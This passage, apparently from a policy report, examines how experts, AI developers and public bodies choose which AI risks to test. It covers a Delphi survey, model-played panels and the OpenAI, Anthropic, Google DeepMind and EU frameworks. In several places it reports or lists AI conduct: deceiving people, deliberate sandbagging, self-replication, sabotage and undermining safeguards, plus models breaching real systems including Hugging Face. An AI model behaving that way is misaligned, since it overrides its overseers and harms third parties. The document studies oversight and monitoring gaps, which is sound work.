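The 24 risks came from the AI Risk Repository. Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm. Each risk therefore had a somewhat different panel, whereas WHO's experts had all compared the same diseases. The ranking could be wrong if specialists in one field are more easily alarmed than those in another.

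For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No violations or minor ones |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
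| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

An outcome counts as catastrophic if it reaches any one of the thresholds. The researchers also calculated each risk's mean severity by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding the results. The two invented experts below would give a risk the same mean severity.

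| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Mean severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 5% | 10% | 35% | 30% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Expert 2 | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 3.5 |

Expert 1 sees a one in five chance of catastrophe and Expert 2 sees none. Financial losses at each level are roughly 100 times as large as at the level below, but mean severity treats the steps as equal. If typical losses at levels 3, 4 and 5 were $10 million, $1 billion and $100 billion, Expert 1 would expect a loss of about $20 billion and Expert 2 about $0.5 billion. The probability of catastrophe is therefore more useful than mean severity to someone worried about the worst outcomes.

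### A near tie at the top

The experts rated every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table shows the five risks with the highest mean severity under business as usual.

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 (95% interval) | Chance with pragmatic mitigations |
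|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems that can, for example, deceive people, help design weapons or spread copies of themselves. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

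The mean severity scores of these five risks are too close to rank them. The first and fifth differ by only 0.05, while pragmatic mitigations lower the scores of the 24 risks by 0.36 to 0.53. The chances of catastrophe separate the five a little better. If we treat the ratings of different risks as independent samples, the gap between dangerous capabilities and false information is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gaps among the other four could easily be due to chance. As with WHO's diseases, the results support tiers better than a strict order.

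The intervals show how much the averages might vary with a different sample of similar experts. They don't account for the possibility that the experts are wrong.

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With pragmatic mitigations, only five stayed above 10%: the three in the table, plus environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). Environmental harm then matched dangerous capabilities, but its estimate came from far fewer experts.

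The experts estimated that mitigations would reduce the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics by more than half, but from power centralisation by only about two-fifths. Saeri and colleagues note that risks with higher ratings had more room to fall, but this alone wouldn't explain the different proportions. The experts may have thought some risks are easier to reduce than others. They may also have imagined different policies, because the researchers described the scenario in a single sentence to avoid anchoring them on a particular level of spending.

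The researchers also asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most, including risks they had not rated. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, picked by 26.8% of experts, about twice the 12.5% expected from random picks. Overreliance on AI came eighth on this question but 20th on mean severity, so the choice of question can change which risks look urgent.

Experts agreed more about who is exposed, rating users and the wider public as the most vulnerable. They gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the developers of general-purpose AI.

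### Overlapping risks and unequal thresholds

Some of the study's risk categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under dangerous capabilities or under weapons and cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues concede that it plausibly belongs in both. Competitive dynamics overlaps with even more of the list. Peter Slattery, one of the study's leaders, calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. If a race led a developer to release a model that helped terrorists, the same catastrophe could count under all three headings. The researchers say they kept the categories broad because finer ones would have made an already long survey unmanageable.

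An overall risk can't be calculated from the individual figures because the risks overlap. Eighteen independent risks with a 10% chance each would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe. If the same few scenarios were behind all the risks, the chance could be as low as 21.5%, the study's highest figure for a single risk. In the study's press release, MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the researchers warn against combining the probabilities.

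The catastrophe thresholds are also not equally severe. Treating $100 billion as equivalent to a million deaths values each death at $100,000. Saeri and colleagues suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They say a single scale for 24 risks is bound to be imprecise, and that fixing this would take a separate Delphi study.

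After testing the survey on six experts, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This left losses between the two figures without a level on the scale. The published scale also doesn't specify whether losses must come from a single event. A risk that cost $25 billion a year would reach $100 billion in four years without a single disaster. The study found that 18 risks could be catastrophic, but some of the experts may have been imagining outcomes much less severe than a million deaths.

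The panel gave every risk at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, which may partly reflect the survey's format. Panellists had to spread 100 points over five levels, and some may have put a few in the last one without thinking of a particular catastrophe. One panellist thought a catastrophe from toxic content alone was unlikely within five years but still left a "small tail risk". Even AI welfare, the possible mistreatment of AI systems that can suffer, got 5%, although the scale had no category for harm to AI and experts struggled to apply it. The researchers left this risk out of their charts for that reason.

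### Would the harm happen without AI?

In a comment on the study's announcement, which Slattery (2026) posted as *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, Vasco Grilo questioned how much of the harm AI would add. He asked whether the probabilities would change much if they covered all sources of risk, not only AI. If they wouldn't, he suggested, AI may have become associated with the risks because people are building it into almost everything, not because it increased them.

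The definitions partly settle which harm to count, because they cover harm from AI rather than, for example, all cyberattacks. But criminals would carry out ransomware attacks even without AI. If they used AI to write some of the code, one expert might count the whole loss and another only the extra damage. A panel member raised this problem, asking whether to judge absolute harm or compare it with a world without AI. A survey could avoid the confusion by asking for both figures.

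### What an average of expert beliefs can support

An average of 21.5% could come from a panel whose members all say about 20%, or from one in which four out of five experts say 5% and the fifth says 87.5%. The study's panel was probably somewhere in between. With about 100 experts rating dangerous capabilities, the width of the interval implies a standard deviation of roughly 25 percentage points. Since nobody can answer below zero, a minority of very high answers probably pulled the mean above the median. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe.

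The results also depend on which experts are asked. Superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, tend to be less worried than AI specialists. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* summarises an older comparison in which AI experts put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by the end of the century at 12%, and the median superforecaster put it at 2.1%.

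*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to bring the two sides together. Among its 22 participants, the concerned experts gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other. A panel's average may therefore depend heavily on how many concerned experts and sceptics the organisers invite. Nobody has been able to score either group on a catastrophe of this kind, so the superforecasters' estimate isn't necessarily the right one.

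Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because generalists may not know enough to tell 24 technical risks apart, which is a good reason if the aim is to rank the risks. They also say the panel's estimates are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. This standard is very loose, since a 21.5% estimate would meet it if the platforms' figure were anywhere from about 2% to 100%.

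Neil Thompson, another of the study's leaders, says in the press release that nuclear power and aviation would treat a 10% risk of catastrophe as intolerable. That is true, but it doesn't follow that these risks exceed the limit, because a safety limit applies to the actual chance of an accident and the researchers describe their figures as expert belief. The study gives regulators good reason to investigate these risks, but it can't show that a risk rated at 12% exceeds the limit while one rated at 8% does not. Several of the catastrophe thresholds, such as a "global loss of privacy", are also so vague that the probabilities will be hard to check in 2030.

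### A ranking of known risks

The study isn't a full horizon scan, because the researchers took every risk from earlier frameworks and fixed the list before the experts saw it. Members of the conservation panel had submitted their own issues, whereas an AI expert who had noticed a new threat could describe it in a comment but not add it to the list for the others to score.

Nobody scored the risks for novelty either. This usefully kept well-known dangers on the list, but the results can't show which risks others have overlooked.

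The researchers also did not ask what people would learn from evaluating each risk, or whether such an evaluation was feasible. The categories are too broad for choosing evaluations. "Dangerous capabilities" includes persuasion, hacking and self-copying, which need quite different tests, but the experts gave the whole category one rating.

The written comments may be more useful for finding things to test, because they can be much more specific than the risk categories. Under "unfair discrimination", for example, one panellist says that many developers just switch on the bias detection in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and trust that it works. A tester could check how much bias the tool misses and how often developers look for the rest.

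Slattery says the results show what experts think is "worth paying attention to now", and they serve that purpose well. A panel choosing evaluations could use them as one of its criteria, but it would still have to collect new risks and split broad risks into narrower ones.

### Language models as the panel

The experts gave their last answers in November 2025, and AI has changed a lot since then. Repeating the study would take months of specialists' time. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested whether language models could replace the experts.

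The panel has five members, all played by the same model. For questions about cybersecurity, the model plays a defensive security specialist, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a threat intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each member receives the same evidence and gives an estimate with a range and reasons. A model also acts as mediator between rounds.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested the panels on questions with known answers. They took published results from three cybersecurity benchmarks, hid the success rate of one AI agent at a time, and asked the panel to estimate it from the other results. BountyBench has results for three types of task, so they hid one of its results at a time. The table shows the average error in percentage points for panels played by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, compared with the error from guessing the average of the remaining results.

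| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Opus 4.1 panel | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The estimates also had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true results, where 1 is perfect. But this is evidence about the models' knowledge more than about the Delphi method, because the panels answered these questions in a single round without feedback. Most of the accuracy came from knowing the agents' names. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of both agents and benchmarks, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. A panel that can recognise a strong model may have much less information to use when a risk is new.

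The panellists were also overconfident if we read their ranges as likely limits. The true value was inside the range only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz then used panels of AI models to repeat three studies that had used human experts, this time with two rounds. In one study, cybersecurity experts had estimated how likely attackers were to develop working malware with the help of AI models of different abilities. The GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5 percentage points, and the Opus panel's by 12.8. The study's two human panels differed from each other by 16.6 points. The models did about as well as another group of experts would have, but because the human panels disagreed this much, matching one of them is weak evidence that the estimates are right.

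In the second study, experts estimated how much AI would help ransomware gangs. They started from estimates of the situation before language models and judged how these would change, which deals with much of Grilo's objection. The model panels came close to the human medians on probabilities but differed on counts, such as the number of attackers. Their ransom figures were also too low. The briefing listed a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000, and the written reasoning showed that most model panellists had multiplied the two, although the question was about the size of a payment once a victim had agreed to pay. With clearer wording, the GPT-5.1 panel came within 6% of the human median. Lorenz and Fritz already knew the human answers when they changed the wording, so the closer match proves little, but finding the ambiguity was useful.

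The models did worse on the third study, about rising sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, both panels' estimates of the ice sheets' contribution were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz also gave the GPT-5.1 panel observations published after the human study, and its estimates fell by 11% to 28%. Updating the human estimates this way would have required reconvening the panel.

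The five roles add little diversity. In the ransomware study, first answers from different roles played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, and the mediator's feedback narrowed this to 0.5. Answers from the same role played by different models differed by 4.8 points at first and by 4.4 after feedback. Agreement among five panellists played by the same model may therefore be little more informative than a single answer from that model. Lorenz and Fritz sensibly recommend judging uncertainty from the first-round answers and from the differences between models.

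The experiments did not test model panels on the 24 AI risks or on the chance of a global catastrophe. In every experiment, people had already chosen the question and assembled the evidence, so the results don't show whether a model panel can find a risk that nobody has listed or pick the most informative evaluation. Newer models may do better at both, but this would need to be tested separately. For now, the stronger case is for using model panels to update estimates between human rounds, much as the CDC rescores a flu virus when new laboratory results arrive.

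## How AI developers and public bodies now choose which risks to test

The Delphi study's expert ranking of AI risks does not oblige developers to test any of them. The companies that build the most capable models mostly decide for themselves which risks to test, under safety policies they write and revise. European rules now determine some of the risks these companies test, and public institutes choose their own topics.

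### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rule. OpenAI "tracks" a type of capability, which means testing for it before each major release, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. Plausible: there is an identifiable way in which advanced AI could lead to severe harm.
2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
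3. Severe: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the same harm, at the same scale or cost, with the tools of 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

OpenAI tracks three types of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has adequate safeguards, and a model that reaches Critical needs them during development too. Test results in these categories can therefore affect how OpenAI develops a model and when it releases it.

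OpenAI doesn't track a risk that fails any one of its criteria, much as the British ecologists dropped any species that scored below 3 on one criterion. Unlike the ecologists, OpenAI publishes no scores, so outsiders can't tell how close a rejected risk came to being tracked. "Net new" also differs from novelty in the biodiversity scan because it concerns what AI makes possible, so a danger that every specialist has heard of can still qualify.

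Risks that fall short may become Research Categories. OpenAI then studies how the harm could happen and how to measure it, and promises to share summaries where feasible. Version 2 lists five:

- acting autonomously over long periods
- "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on tests
- self-replication
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

OpenAI moved nuclear risks from its tracked list to a lower tier in 2025. It cited physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Only the first reason concerns the size of the risk, since the second is about whether OpenAI can measure it.

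OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, arguing that the problem mostly needs society-wide solutions and didn't fit its definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi called this "entirely unpersuasive" in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He pointed out that the first version's Critical threshold had described content that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Such content would be dangerous whether or not society also had to respond. Fortune (2025) reported that specialists were split over the new framework as a whole, and that some praised its clearer risk categories.

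OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the group's members, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee oversees this process, and the board can reverse a decision. Outside experts may advise, but they can't add a risk to the list.

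OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical threshold. By 18 August 2026, it had evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on 3 September, still applied the existing framework and confirmed that the model had reached that threshold.

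### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind change their lists

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds but has no comparable checklist for choosing them. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, covers only the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. It lists four situations that call for stronger safeguards. The first is AI help with existing types of chemical or biological weapons, and the second is AI help with new types. The third is an AI system with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, such as the training of its successors. The fourth is automated research in fields where rapid progress could threaten international security, including energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself.

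For now, Anthropic tests the fourth only for AI research. It gives three reasons: AI systems are probably strongest there, faster AI research would speed up every other threat, and the field is "more tractable to assess". The first two are good reasons to start with AI research, but the third has weakened. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its public log of changes in February that it was becoming hard to rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage instead of relying on those assessments alone.

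The log records changes to the list. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes and split its threshold for AI research in two. In May 2026 it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to match the threat more closely. Omissions are harder to trace. Earlier versions of the list also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which have no threshold among the current four, but Anthropic doesn't mention them in its short log entry on the February 2026 rewrite and refers readers to a separate explanation.

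Cyberattacks aren't among the four either, although OpenAI tracks them. In August, Axios reported that Anthropic had found evidence of its own models breaching real-world systems during evaluations. Anthropic also tests its models for capabilities outside the four, including hacking. The four thresholds cover the capabilities for which it has published in advance what it thinks a developer should do.

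Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels. To set them, the company works out how a model could cause severe harm in a given field and then identifies the minimum capability the model would need to do it. Google DeepMind (2025) added a level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion. The two developers reached opposite conclusions about much the same risk, which suggests that the choice depended heavily on their criteria.

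In April 2026 Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels in certain fields. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, these trigger assessment and safeguards when a risk has become significant but hasn't yet reached the critical level. They give earlier warning, but like OpenAI's Research Categories, they only help with risks that somebody at the company has already thought of.

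### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. Under the Act's definition, as quoted by the regulatory consultancy Emergo by UL, a systemic risk must be specific to the models' high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. That impact can come from the models' reach or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

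Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out a voluntary way to comply. Every company that signs their safety chapter must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

A signatory can't leave one out because it is hard to measure.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list risks that could arise from the model in the five areas of harm in the Act's definition. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and damage to democratic processes as examples. Signatories must consider what is known about similar models, including incidents and near misses, as well as information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific panel. They then analyse the nature and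 sources of each risk, decide which are systemic, and must assess those too.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that companies have to identify and assess systemic risks before major decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an old one. They must repeat the process until every identified risk is acceptable. The first sorting matters a great deal because a risk that the company decides isn't systemic needs no further assessment.

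The scientific panel is a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office. Under the Act, it can send the European Commission a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model meets the conditions for the stricter rules. The Commission can then choose to demand information or evaluate the model. Because an alert concerns a particular model, it is poorly suited to warning about a risk that no current model clearly poses. The panel's other findings could be more useful for that, because signatories must consider them when they draw up their lists.

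The code has already affected OpenAI's choices. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the code and a California law. This document includes harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed from its own framework. It also covers much smaller disasters, including single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

Requiring a company to assess a risk doesn't guarantee a useful evaluation. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of three of the four mandatory risks, but it describes its approach to the fourth, manipulation, as "exploratory". It is still developing a method for that risk and has set no capability levels. It argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, which is reasonable for influence campaigns because they depend on how people use a model.

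OpenAI's published list contains exactly the four risks that the code makes mandatory. If OpenAI found other serious candidates when it searched for more risks, it has not made them public.

### Britain's institute and the International AI Safety Report

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, chooses its topics within limits set by ministers. When the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. The government also set up a team on criminal misuse. The research agenda that followed covered cyberattacks, dangerous uses of biology and chemistry, crime, autonomous systems, AI's influence on people and society's resilience.

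These are sensible subjects for a security body, but the change came from a political decision about its purpose. No published scores compared the topics. The institute can still study risks that developers leave off their main lists. For instance, its staff have surveyed how many people in Britain use AI for emotional support, which laboratory tests of a model couldn't show.

The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence, so its choice of topics affects what policymakers read about more than what anyone tests. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, and its writers have the final say over the content, and a panel nominated by governments and international bodies advises them. The team publishes a full report about once a year, with shorter updates in between when the evidence changes. The second report focused on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Such a report can cover a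 risk that has no good test, but a review of published evidence will usually identify a new threat later than a scan for weak signals would.

No developer or public body appears to run a repeated, scored scan for new AI risks. The MIT and Queensland study used scores and several rounds, but it covered a fixed list of known risks and has run only once. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI promised a continual search for "unknown unknowns", meaning categories of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. Version 2 replaced this search with a "holistic risk assessment" that draws on internal research and outside feedback. The new assessment might find the same risks, but OpenAI gives no timetable, scoring rule or list of candidates that would let anyone check.

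### Emotional dependence on chatbots under two rules

Suppose someone proposes emotional dependence on chatbots as a candidate risk. Some users might withdraw from other people, or be badly harmed when a chatbot encourages their delusions or changes its behaviour. The table applies OpenAI's five criteria and the three parts of the EU definition to this risk. The verdicts were made for this example, and neither OpenAI nor the AI Office has published its own.

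| Rule | Criterion | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Plausible | Pass | Dependence could contribute to suicide or severe mental illness |
| OpenAI | Measurable | Doubtful | Testers can grade a chatbot's replies, but dependence develops over months |
| OpenAI | Severe | Doubtful | It depends on whether harm to separate users adds up |
| OpenAI | Net new | Probably pass | Companion chatbots existed in 2021, but were less capable and had far fewer users |
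| OpenAI | Instantaneous or irremediable | Probably fail | The harm builds slowly, and a developer can change the chatbot |
| EU | Specific to high-impact capabilities | Doubtful | Weaker chatbots can also make people dependent |
| EU | Significant impact on the EU market | Pass | Chatbots have a wide reach and could affect public health |
| EU | Can spread at scale | Pass | One model can serve millions of people through many products |

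Emotional dependence would probably fail the fifth criterion of OpenAI's rule because it is slow and reversible, even if the total harm were large. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. If one in 200 of a million such users were gravely harmed, that would be 5,000 people, enough to meet the "thousands" in OpenAI's definition of severe.

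Under the EU code, by contrast, slow harm can count, and the number of users strengthens the case. The code also lists public mental health as an example of what companies should consider, so a signatory would struggle to justify leaving dependence off its first list. The company could still drop it at the next step by arguing that the risk isn't specific to the most capable models. A sceptic at the AI Office might reply that better memory and more natural conversation make dependence more likely, and an evaluation could test this by comparing stronger and weaker models.

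The two rules therefore differ most on slow harm spread over many people. OpenAI's criteria would exclude it almost immediately, while the code requires at least an argument for excluding it.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes a new set of tests for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI used them to compare the August and October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model, with another language model grading the replies against OpenAI's policy. The tests are a useful check on what the chatbot writes, but they don't measure whether people become dependent. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also has no threshold for emotional dependence that would hold back a release.

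### What the public can learn about rejected risks

| Body | Who settles the list | Public record of rejected risks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, with board oversight | Reasons for categories removed or moved down, and a list of Research Categories |
| Anthropic | The company | Log of changes to thresholds, with earlier versions |
| Google DeepMind | The company | Announcements of new versions, but no list of rejected candidates |
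| EU code | The drafters for four risks, each signatory for the rest | None required; fuller reports go to the AI Office |
| UK AI Security Institute | Ministers set the remit, staff choose the work | Some broad exclusions, but no list of candidates |
| International AI Safety Report | The chair and writers | No list of rejected topics |

OpenAI's record is the most useful of these because anyone can read and dispute its reasons for dropping persuasion. Its Research Categories also serve as a public list of risks that nearly qualified for tracking. But OpenAI's explanations cover only risks it once tracked. If an employee proposed tracking emotional dependence and the advisory group rejected the idea, the framework wouldn't require OpenAI to publish that decision.

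Anthropic's log clearly shows when a threshold changed. For several versions it also links to a copy with the changes marked, and it lists some of the company's lapses, such as evaluations finished three days late. It doesn't record which other thresholds the company considered. Under the code, signatories report to the AI Office on how they identified risks. The office could ask why something is missing, but the public versions of these reports are summaries.

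*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 developers' safety policies included rules for updating the policies. These rules help readers follow what a company changed, but they don't create a record of the risks it decided to leave out. Without that record, nobody can calculate the recall of the company's choices about which risks to test, because a risk it considered and rejected looks the same as one it never noticed.

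### Should insiders choose?

Developers can test models nobody else has seen, which is the best argument for leaving the choice to them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company decided on 7 August, almost four weeks before Astra's release, that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The company then extended its monitoring to all uses of Astra with tools. An outside panel would have needed access to the model to reach the same conclusion, and sharing an unreleased model that has such abilities is itself risky.

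Insiders can also act quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, whereas WHO went six years without a new full list of priority diseases. Insiders control what happens after a test, while a university panel can only make recommendations. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and kept on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

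The main objection is that the company choosing the tests also stands to lose from bad results. OpenAI says its stricter security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Each new tracked category is another possible reason to delay a product, and the executives responsible for the product have the final say over the list. There is no proof that commercial pressure led OpenAI to drop persuasion from the list, and its August pauses show that it sometimes accepts delays because of a worrying result. But without scores or minutes, outsiders have no good way to judge whether a close decision was made on its merits.

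The people who look for new risks also depend on the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Even if OpenAI is right, a newspaper report and a company denial give the public a weak basis for trusting that someone inside is still looking for new risks.

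Companies can also change what a test result commits them to. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recounts in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following on its own. It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but a test is less useful if a bad result no longer leads to a known decision.

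Developers' lists also favour risks that can be measured. OpenAI made measurability a criterion, Anthropic started with the research field that is easiest to assess, and OpenAI has no capability levels for manipulation. This is the streetlight effect that WHO tried to reduce when it redesigned its list of pathogens. The preference is defensible because a bad test can take up months of specialists' time and falsely reassure people. OpenAI's Research Categories are a fair compromise if the company funds work on better tests, but its framework sets no budget or deadline for moving a risk out of them.

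In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had recognised this kind of risk more than a year earlier, when it listed long-range autonomy, including a model carrying out a cyberattack without human direction, as a Research Category. But this did not ensure that it monitored the right runs. It had concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses and training runs it considered most dangerous, and had not covered all runs in which models used tools. After the breach, it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models above a set level of capability.

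## What the scans have in common and where they err

The table compares OpenAI's list of tracked risks with the other cases. The list isn't a horizon scan, but OpenAI draws it up in much the same way, by having a few people judge possible threats on little evidence.

| Case | Source of candidates | Panel | Criteria | Interval | Output | Later check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global biodiversity | Panellists and their contacts | 26 (2026) | Novelty and impact in one score | Yearly | 15 issues | Review of the first list, mostly by its own panel | 5 of 15 had widespread effects |
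| British invasive species | Existing lists, literature, experts' knowledge | 28 (2013) | Arrival, establishment and impact, multiplied | 2013, 2019, 2025 | 92 species (2013) | Records of arrivals over ten years | 31 of 92 arrived |
| WHO diseases | Earlier list and experts' proposals | 24 (2017) | Weighted criteria, including spread and severity | 2015, 2017, 2018, 2024 | Diseases that most need research | Five later emergencies | 2 named in advance, or 4 with close relatives |
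| CDC influenza tool | Flu viruses found in animals | CDC and outside experts | Ten elements, weighted in two ways | As evidence arrives | Two scores per virus | No flu pandemic since 2009 | Unknown |
| English health technologies | Companies, journals, agencies, clinicians | Staff and outside specialists | Innovation, plus benefit, cost or effect on services | Continuous | Briefings | Expert opinion after three to five years | 71% recall, 14% precision |
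| 24 AI risks | Earlier frameworks | 272 (2025) | Severity by 2030 | Once | Ratings of all 24 | Not yet due | Unknown |
| OpenAI's tracked risks | Internal research and outside feedback | Internal advisers and the chief executive | Five criteria, all required | Irregular | Three types of capability | None published | Unknown |

The results don't show which panel was best, because the panels' outcomes weren't equally easy to check. A species' arrival in Britain can usually be checked against a dated record, but whether an issue had "widespread effects" is a matter of opinion.

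Even a count of clear events can hide large differences between groups of species. Peyton and colleagues found that seven of the nine land invertebrates on the British list had arrived, but only two of the 18 freshwater invertebrates. Some land invertebrates spread easily, and people are more likely to notice them. The groups of experts may also have meant different things by the same score.

Insisting on clear events limits what a scan can find. *Trouble on the horizon*, which applies futures research to biological invasions, argues that lists of named species aren't true horizon scans because they deal with the near term, whereas a true scan would look for the political, economic and technological changes that will shape later invasions. An AI panel that accepted only candidates with a yes-or-no outcome might predict well which known behaviours will spread to other models, but it would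 have little to say about harms that nobody can yet define.

How broadly an entry is worded affects its score too. *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, a scan with 27 participants, warns that a very broad issue, such as "regulation of bioengineering", typically scores higher than a specific one because it includes many smaller issues. A broad entry is also more likely to come true in some form, which gives it a second advantage when someone later checks the list.

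What counts as a mistake depends on the scan's criteria. Listing a famous danger breaks a biodiversity panel's novelty rule, but a WHO committee that omits one may have failed at its main task. The timing of the scores also matters. CDC can trace a changed score to a new finding about one virus. WHO changes its committee each year to limit bias, according to Si Mehand and colleagues, so a disease may move up or down because different people are judging it.

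### A test on the Great Barrier Reef

All these cases rely on expert judgement, which researchers can test with questions whose answers arrive within months. One method they have tested is the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), a version of Delphi. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) asked 76 people 14 questions about future events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as the number of crown-of-thorns starfish that divers would count on one reef. They could later check the answers to 13 of the questions.

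For each question, participants privately gave a lower limit, an upper limit, a best estimate and their confidence that the truth lay between the limits. The organisers then converted every range to 80% confidence. If someone gave a best estimate of 10, limits of 7 and 16, and 60% confidence, the organisers would move both limits a third further from the best estimate, to 6 and 18.

The organisers randomly divided the participants into eight groups and showed each group its members' anonymous answers. The groups exchanged comments by email for ten days through a facilitator, who asked people with high and low estimates to explain them. The participants then answered again in private, without having to agree, and the organisers averaged the answers. Of the original 76 people, 58 finished.

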